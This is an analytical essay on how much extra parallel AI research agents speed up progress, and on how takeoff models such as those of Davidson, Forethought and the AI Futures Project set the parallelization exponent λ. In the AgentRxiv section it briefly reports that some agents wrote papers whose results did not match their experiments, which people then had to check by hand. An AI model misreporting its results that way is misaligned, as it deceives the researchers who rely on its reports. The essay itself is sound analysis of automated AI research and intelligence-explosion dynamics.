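Different instructions can help even when the weights are identical. Wen and colleagues asked teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model with only a much weaker model to supervise it. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of adjusting existing methods.

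In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each copy in one team started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as examining the model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. That team scored 0.97 after 800 agent-hours. Copies without such suggestions quickly settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score.

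To track the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues sorted them into 11 families. The team without suggestions soon concentrated on a few of them, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there was only one team of each kind. Both teams had nine members, so the comparison cannot show how different directions affect λ.

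Asking the model to write a long list of specific ideas in advance worked much worse. Many of the ideas again involved self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Some ideas sounded good but failed in practice. Copies that had to follow the list could not switch to something better after an early failure.

Models seem better at listing broad directions. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, collected sets of 150 stories, slogans or unusual uses for everyday objects from three models. The method with the best combination of variety, quality and cost had the model first propose five broad directions and then write 30 answers in each, with an added request to stand out from other likely answers. These were creative tasks, and none required days of work to find out whether an idea worked.

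Vaguer requests for originality work less reliably. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write like a poet who avoids clichés, the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *TIDE* (2026) describes agents that search files for problems that need fixing. Telling each later agent to look for problems the others would miss improved results in one setting and worsened them in another.

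Copies can also start from different information. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) reports a small test in which a model used information about each of 24 scientists to suggest a research direction for them. The suggestions fell into 22 distinct groups. In *Nova* (2024), a model repeatedly planned what to read and searched for it, and produced 3.4 times as many unique, novel ideas as it did without these steps.

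Assigned roles, which helped in the graphics-chip experiments, combine different instructions with different information. But adding more variety may stop helping at some point. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that a simulated scientific community called VirSci did best with eight members and a diversity setting of 50%.

### Sharing papers between groups of agents

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested whether groups of agents would make faster progress if they could read each other's papers. Each group, or "laboratory", repeatedly read earlier work, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Their goal was to find instructions that would help a small OpenAI model solve 500 mathematics problems. The model got 70.2% right without help.

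| Arrangement | Papers written | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory that cannot read its earlier papers | 40 | 73.8% | – |
| One laboratory that can | 40 | 78.2% | $92 |
| Three laboratories that share papers | 120 | 79.8% | $280 |

The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If that means seven papers each, the three had written 21 in total, almost as many as the single laboratory. If we allow for slightly slower work in parallel, λ was about 1 up to that point.

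The later papers added much less. Three laboratories finished 1.6 percentage points ahead of one, or eight problems out of 500. Some of that may be luck, because the highest of 120 noisy scores will usually beat the highest of 40. Schmidgall and Moor ran three more single laboratories, whose best scores averaged 77.4%, compared with 78.7% for the three that shared.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. Some of the agents' papers reported results that did not match their experiments, so people had to check the programs and their output by hand. Copies with the same weaknesses might accept such a paper and build on it.

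### Accidental repeats and shared habits

Better communication prevents repeated work only if the agent that would have repeated it does something different and useful instead. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that research agents often write nearly the same program again, and that a shared memory reduces this. In the TIDE experiments, merging duplicate reports after agents had finished working separately did not help, because the agents had found only a couple of distinct problems between them. Agents need to learn what others have found while they are still working, so that they can look elsewhere.

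Once copies can read each other's work, however, shared habits appear to hold back progress more than accidental repeats do. Both teams in the Anthropic experiment could share findings, yet the one without different directions finished far behind. Sharing may have caused some of that team's convergence, since people also copy early successes. Sharing is a less likely explanation for the Athanor team, which chose its dataset in the first hour, long before the copies began to exchange notes or models.

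The best-of-N model allows a rough comparison of the losses from exact repeats and from correlation between attempts. Suppose a third of 100 attempts are exact repeats, roughly the rate in the water-pollution experiment. If results follow a normal distribution, replacing every repeat with a new attempt raises the expected gain by only about 6%, while reducing the correlation between attempts from 0.77 to 0.2 raises it by 87%. These correlations come from forecasting and could be different in research, and extra attempts are worth more when the distribution has a heavier tail. But the gap is large enough to suggest that companies should put more effort into making copies differ than into removing the last few repeats.

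Many of these shared habits are defaults rather than gaps in knowledge. The copies in the Anthropic experiment could pursue other approaches once somebody suggested them, so they had the necessary knowledge but did not use it unprompted. Because copies readily accept assignments, a company can correct such habits easily if it knows which directions to assign.

Instructions cannot as easily make up for knowledge that every copy lacks, such as which battery materials failed in unpublished experiments. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 older models all failed the same 160 of about 12,000 test questions, or 1.3%. Research may have many more of these shared gaps, but no answer key to reveal them. Researchers could look for them by collecting discoveries that people made after a model's training data ended, asking thousands of copies to propose solutions to the same problems,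 and counting the discoveries that no copy proposes.

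## What AI takeoff models assume about parallel researchers

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI improves once AI does AI research. A company might then have thousands of times as many researchers as before, so modellers must assume how much the extra researchers would help. Forecasters usually call λ, or a similar discount on parallel labour, the parallelization penalty, and they use values from 0.1 to 0.7. The name is confusing because a "penalty" of 0.7 means a smaller loss than one of 0.1.

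### Four models

Tom Davidson built an early takeoff model for a 2023 report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. The model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson and Houlden's later model, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts when AI can do all AI research. It keeps computing power fixed and estimates how fast AI could improve its own software. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. A simpler model of AI timelines uses the lowest values.

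| Model | λ | What the exponent applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 0.7 | Labour and computing power combined |
| Forethought | 0.6 | Labour and computing power combined |
| AI Futures Model | about 0.5 | Coding labour only |
| Simpler timelines model | 0.1 to 0.3 | Human and AI labour combined |

The values are hard to compare because they apply to different inputs. Forethought's model applies its exponent of 0.6 to a research input that is half labour and half computing power. If a company doubles its researchers but not its chips, the exponent is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and research speeds up by 23% instead of 52%.

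The support for 0.7 is thin. A reviewer of Davidson's model noted that its interactive version cited a 2020 paper by Besiroglu on machine learning, whose estimates run from 0.02 to 0.13. Davidson replied that rising pay and weaker recruits explain part of the loss that such studies find. The model's investment figures already allowed for slow growth in the number of researchers, and copies of an AI model do not get worse as their number grows. Both points are reasonable, but they do not establish a specific value, and Davidson accepted that the true loss might be larger than 0.7 implies.

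Another critic noticed that the exponent also shrinks gains unrelated to parallel work. If AI assistants let the same number of people work twice as fast, there are no extra researchers to duplicate work, but an exponent of 0.7 on all research inputs would still reduce the gain from 100% to 62%.

A large change in λ had only a moderate effect on the 2023 model's forecasts. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, an online exchange about the model, discusses lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1. This delays full automation by five years under the model's "best guess" settings (from 2040 to 2045), but by only two years under its "aggressive" settings. At λ = 0.1, a tenfold increase in research inputs makes research only 26% faster, compared with five times as fast at 0.7. The delay is limited because AI in this model also improves when companies spend more on chips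 for training. These forecasts are old and cover the years before AI can do everything. λ could matter more afterwards, when the number of AI researchers can grow much faster.

### Thirty times as many researchers, each thirty times as fast

Forethought works through a case in which an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies of an AI model, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Computing power for experiments stays the same. The pace of software progress then rises by a factor of

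(30^λ × 30)^α

where α is labour's share of the research input, which Forethought puts at 0.5. With λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Having each one think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast.

Changing λ has a limited effect here because it applies only to the number of copies. The table also shows the results if the company used the same 900-fold increase in labour entirely for more copies or entirely for faster ones.

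| λ | 900 times as many researchers | 30 times as many, 30 times as fast | 900 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 times the pace | 7.7 times | 30 times |
| 0.6 | 7.7 times | 15 times | 30 times |
| 0.8 | 15 times | 21 times | 30 times |

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the first jump less than three times as large in Forethought's case, but almost eight times as large if the company adds only copies. Davidson has argued that if λ is very low, a company can gain a lot by running fewer copies at higher speed. At λ = 0.2, switching from 900 ordinary copies to 30 fast ones would almost quadruple the pace. A company can trade copies for speed only until each copy runs as fast as its chips allow.

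Later improvements may bring more copies rather than faster ones. Forethought cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimates that a millionfold increase in effective compute (chips and better software combined) might give a company 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. By the same formula, research would speed up by a factor of 4 at λ = 0.2 and 32 at λ = 0.8. The copies would also be much more capable, which the formula leaves out.

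Forethought's main simulation instead applies λ to the whole research input, so λ reduces the benefit of faster thinking as well. A 900-fold increase in labour would then multiply the pace by 900^0.3, or 7.7, about half as much as in the worked case. The simulation draws the size of the first jump at random from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, rather than using either figure directly. Forethought chose these values after comparing several kinds of estimate.

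### Speeding up or slowing down

After the first jump, better software lets the company run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. At the same time, improvements become harder to find. In Forethought's simulation, software S improves at a rate proportional to

(L^α · C^(1−α))^λ · S^(1−β)

where L is research labour and C is computing power. C is fixed, and L grows in proportion to S because better software supplies more labour. Each time software doubles, the next doubling takes

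2^(β − λα)

times as long as the last one. Progress therefore speeds up if λα is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. With Forethought's central values, λα is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before.

Forethought also expresses this as a ratio, r = λα/β, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research labour ever spent on it doubles. Progress speeds up when r is above 1. Forethought's central values give r = 1.2.

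The effect of λ depends on whether a modeller holds r or β fixed. Suppose software has recently doubled every three months, as Forethought assumes, and the first jump makes progress eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes 11 days. The table shows how long a doubling would take after software has doubled ten times, ignoring any limit on how good it can get.

| λ | With r fixed at 1.2 | With β fixed at 0.25 |
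|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 days | 32 days |
| 0.6 | 8 days | 8 days |
| 0.8 | 7 days | 4 days |

When r is fixed, progress speeds up at every λ in the table, and a higher λ only makes it speed up more sharply. If r were fixed below 1, progress would slow down at every λ. When β is fixed instead, progress slows down if λ is below 0.5 and speeds up if λ is above 0.5.

Forethought holds the ratio r fixed when it varies λα, because past data show r much more clearly than they show λ or β separately. A higher λ in the past would therefore imply a higher β.

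This reasoning is sound if λ stays the same when AI replaces people. But r is estimated from the work of human researchers, and AI copies may duplicate each other's work more or less than people do. How hard the next improvement is to find should not depend on who is looking for it, so a change in λ would change r but not β. If λ is 0.6 for people but 0.4 for copies, r falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and progress slows down instead of speeding up. If λ is 0.8 for copies, r rises to 1.6.

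Forethought makes several other adjustments to r. It starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of training computer-vision models doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. It raises this figure to 4 because better training and later refinements also make models more capable, then lowers it to 1.2 because computing power would stop growing and returns tend to worsen as a field matures. It doesn't adjust for the possibility that copies have a different λ from people, which could change r as much as some of these adjustments do.

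Forethought draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimates a probability of about 60% that progress will speed up at first. It also estimates a probability of about 60% that AI will make more than three years of progress in a single year, and about 20% that it will make more than ten. For λα it uses a range of 0.15 to 0.6. If labour's share is 0.5, λ is between 0.3 and 1.2, which excludes the average of about 0.2 from statistical studies. Forethought also draws the first jump separately from λα, even though a low λ should make both the first jump and the later acceleration smaller. Drawing them separately probably understates the chance of very fast and very slow outcomes when r is above 1.

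### Coding labour and research taste

The AI Futures Model divides AI research into writing code and choosing experiments. Its λ of about 0.5 applies only to writing code. If AI tools are equivalent to having 1.8 times as many programmers, as the model's builders estimated in an early version, coding goes about 34% faster. The same tools would make coding only 6% to 19% faster with the simpler timelines model's λ of 0.1 to 0.3.

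Coding speed and computing power then together determine how many experiments a company can run. Neither can fully replace the other, so even unlimited programmers would speed up research only up to a limit. That limit is very uncertain, with a 90% range of about 2 to 200 times the normal pace.

The model multiplies the number of experiments by the company's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting them. The company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste, so a thousand identical copies have the same taste as one. For choosing experiments, this amounts to a λ of zero. That seems too low, since a large team can explore more directions than a single researcher, although copies that think alike would gain less from team size than people would.

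Because of this design, λ matters less to the model's fastest scenarios than to Forethought's. Progress can keep speeding up without more chips or programmers if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. For this to happen, taste must double more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, a condition that does not depend on λ. Under one set of the builders' parameters, the probability of meeting this condition was 38%.

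In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with new evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Using METR's guess about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a probability below 4%.

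For their main calculation, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's existing ranges for all its parameters, including λ, and selected the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In the median of these futures, AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in February 2027. They also considered why the model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

A higher λ could explain part of the surprise, but so could faster or more capable AI researchers. If extra parallel labour alone had made software progress 1.7 times as fast, it would have taken about six times as much labour at λ = 0.6 and about 200 times as much at λ = 0.2, according to Forethought's formula. An AI company could narrow this down by publishing how much work its agents do and how much of the gain comes from people finishing their own work sooner.

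### What AI researchers expect

In a survey that Forethought cites, five AI researchers considered how AI progress would be affected by having 30 times as many researchers, each 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the total effect ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. When they estimated the separate benefits, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, and combined them, the average was 14. Forethought doubles these figures to get the effect on software, because it attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power.

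Researchers interviewed for "AI 2027" thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Forethought's worked formula, which gives computing power an exponent of 0.5, would make them 68% slower. Their answer suggests that computing power matters less than Forethought assumes, and labour perhaps more. From this estimate and a few other assumptions, "AI 2027" calculates that the 900-fold increase in labour would make software progress 21 times as fast.

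The formula from the worked case can convert each of these answers into a value of λ:

| Estimate | Speed-up of software progress | λ, if labour's share is 0.5 | Labour's share, if λ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five researchers, total effect | 10 times | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Same five researchers, separate benefits | 28 times | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Interviews about computing power | 21 times | 0.79 | 0.56 |
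| Median that Forethought chose | 8 times | 0.22 | 0.38 |

The same five people's answers imply a λ of either 0.35 or 0.96, depending on how the interviewer asked. The last column shows that a moderate change in labour's share would explain the differences equally well. Interviews like these are useful for estimating the first jump as a whole, but are poor evidence about λ. Forethought's median of 8 fits a λ close to the statistical average, although Forethought chose 8 partly because earlier AI models may already have made the easiest improvements before AI takes over all the research.

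In the "slow corporation" thought experiment, an AI company has a thirtieth of its present researchers, and each of them thinks at a thirtieth of normal speed. A company with 900 researchers would have 30, each needing a month to do a day's work. Under Forethought's formula, this company would take 15 years to make a year of software progress at λ = 0.6, and almost eight years at λ = 0.2. The argument is that anyone who expects such a company to achieve almost nothing should expect a very large gain from the opposite change.

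The argument works only if adding labour speeds research up as much as removing labour slows it down, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Suppose 30 people work on a project in which 5% of the work must be done in sequence. By Amdahl's law, cutting the team to one person would make the project take 12 times as long, but increasing it to 900 would make the project only 1.6 times as fast. Computing power creates a similar asymmetry. In the slow company, chips would sit idle while people decided what to run, but in the fast one, researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

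### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell's objection to a constant λ, that it allows arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers, applies to these models too. Forethought limits how good software can eventually become, but not how quickly it can improve. With its exponent of 0.3 on labour, doubling the quality of AI software in one minute instead of three months would take about 10^17 times as much labour. The formula allows this even though many of the experiments would take far longer than a minute to run.

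Forethought also tested a version in which companies have to train each new AI model from scratch. As progress speeds up, they use some of their software improvements to shorten training instead of making models more capable. The results barely changed. But the test covers only one of the steps that must happen in order, and it assumes that companies can keep shortening it.

Trammell argues that a company could not skip these steps by getting enough chips to try everything at once. Even if each parameter in a 10-trillion-parameter AI model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to use the results of earlier experiments to choose later ones.

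In Trammell's model, the ceiling on useful research effort rises as methods for dividing and recombining the work improve. Trammell cites Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as one example. The team of agents that did worse when it grew from 64 members to 100 may have reached such a ceiling.

What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose that each time technology doubles, the number of AI researchers quadruples, and keeping up the same percentage growth takes twice as much useful research. Below the ceiling, λ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

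| When technology doubles, the ceiling rises | Effect on the growth rate | Trammell's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times or more | Doubles | The ceiling makes no difference, and growth explodes |
| 3 times | Rises by half | Growth still explodes, but more slowly |
| 2 times | Stays the same | Growth may be faster than before automation, but it does not keep speeding up |

If the ceiling rose by less than a factor of two in this example, growth would slow down.

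The ceiling weakens a common argument for explosive growth. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) find that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. They infer that once AI does the research, progress will keep speeding up. Trammell accepts that if software had improved more slowly than research effort grew, there would be no explosion with other inputs fixed. But faster improvement in the past no longer guarantees an explosion, because the number of AI researchers may outgrow the methods for coordinating them.

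Past data are also a poor guide to how high the ceiling is. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, almost all past data come from below the ceiling, where λ could look constant even if it falls sharply with larger numbers of researchers.

The ceiling would limit the gain from adding researchers, but AI could still speed up research in other ways. Trammell notes that each copy could become more capable, and Davidson's argument for running fewer, faster copies would strengthen once extra copies added little. But faster copies would not shorten experiments. In personal forecasts, Halstead allows for unknown steps that also can't be sped up this way by assuming, in a quarter of the simulated futures, that it takes at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

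Trammell suggests running increasingly large groups of agents on the same problem, and also looking at past improvements to a small program such as NanoGPT, nanochat's predecessor. If most of the improvements work independently, many researchers could have found them at the same time. If each one helps only after the earlier ones are in place, researchers probably had to find them in sequence, and more people would have saved little time.
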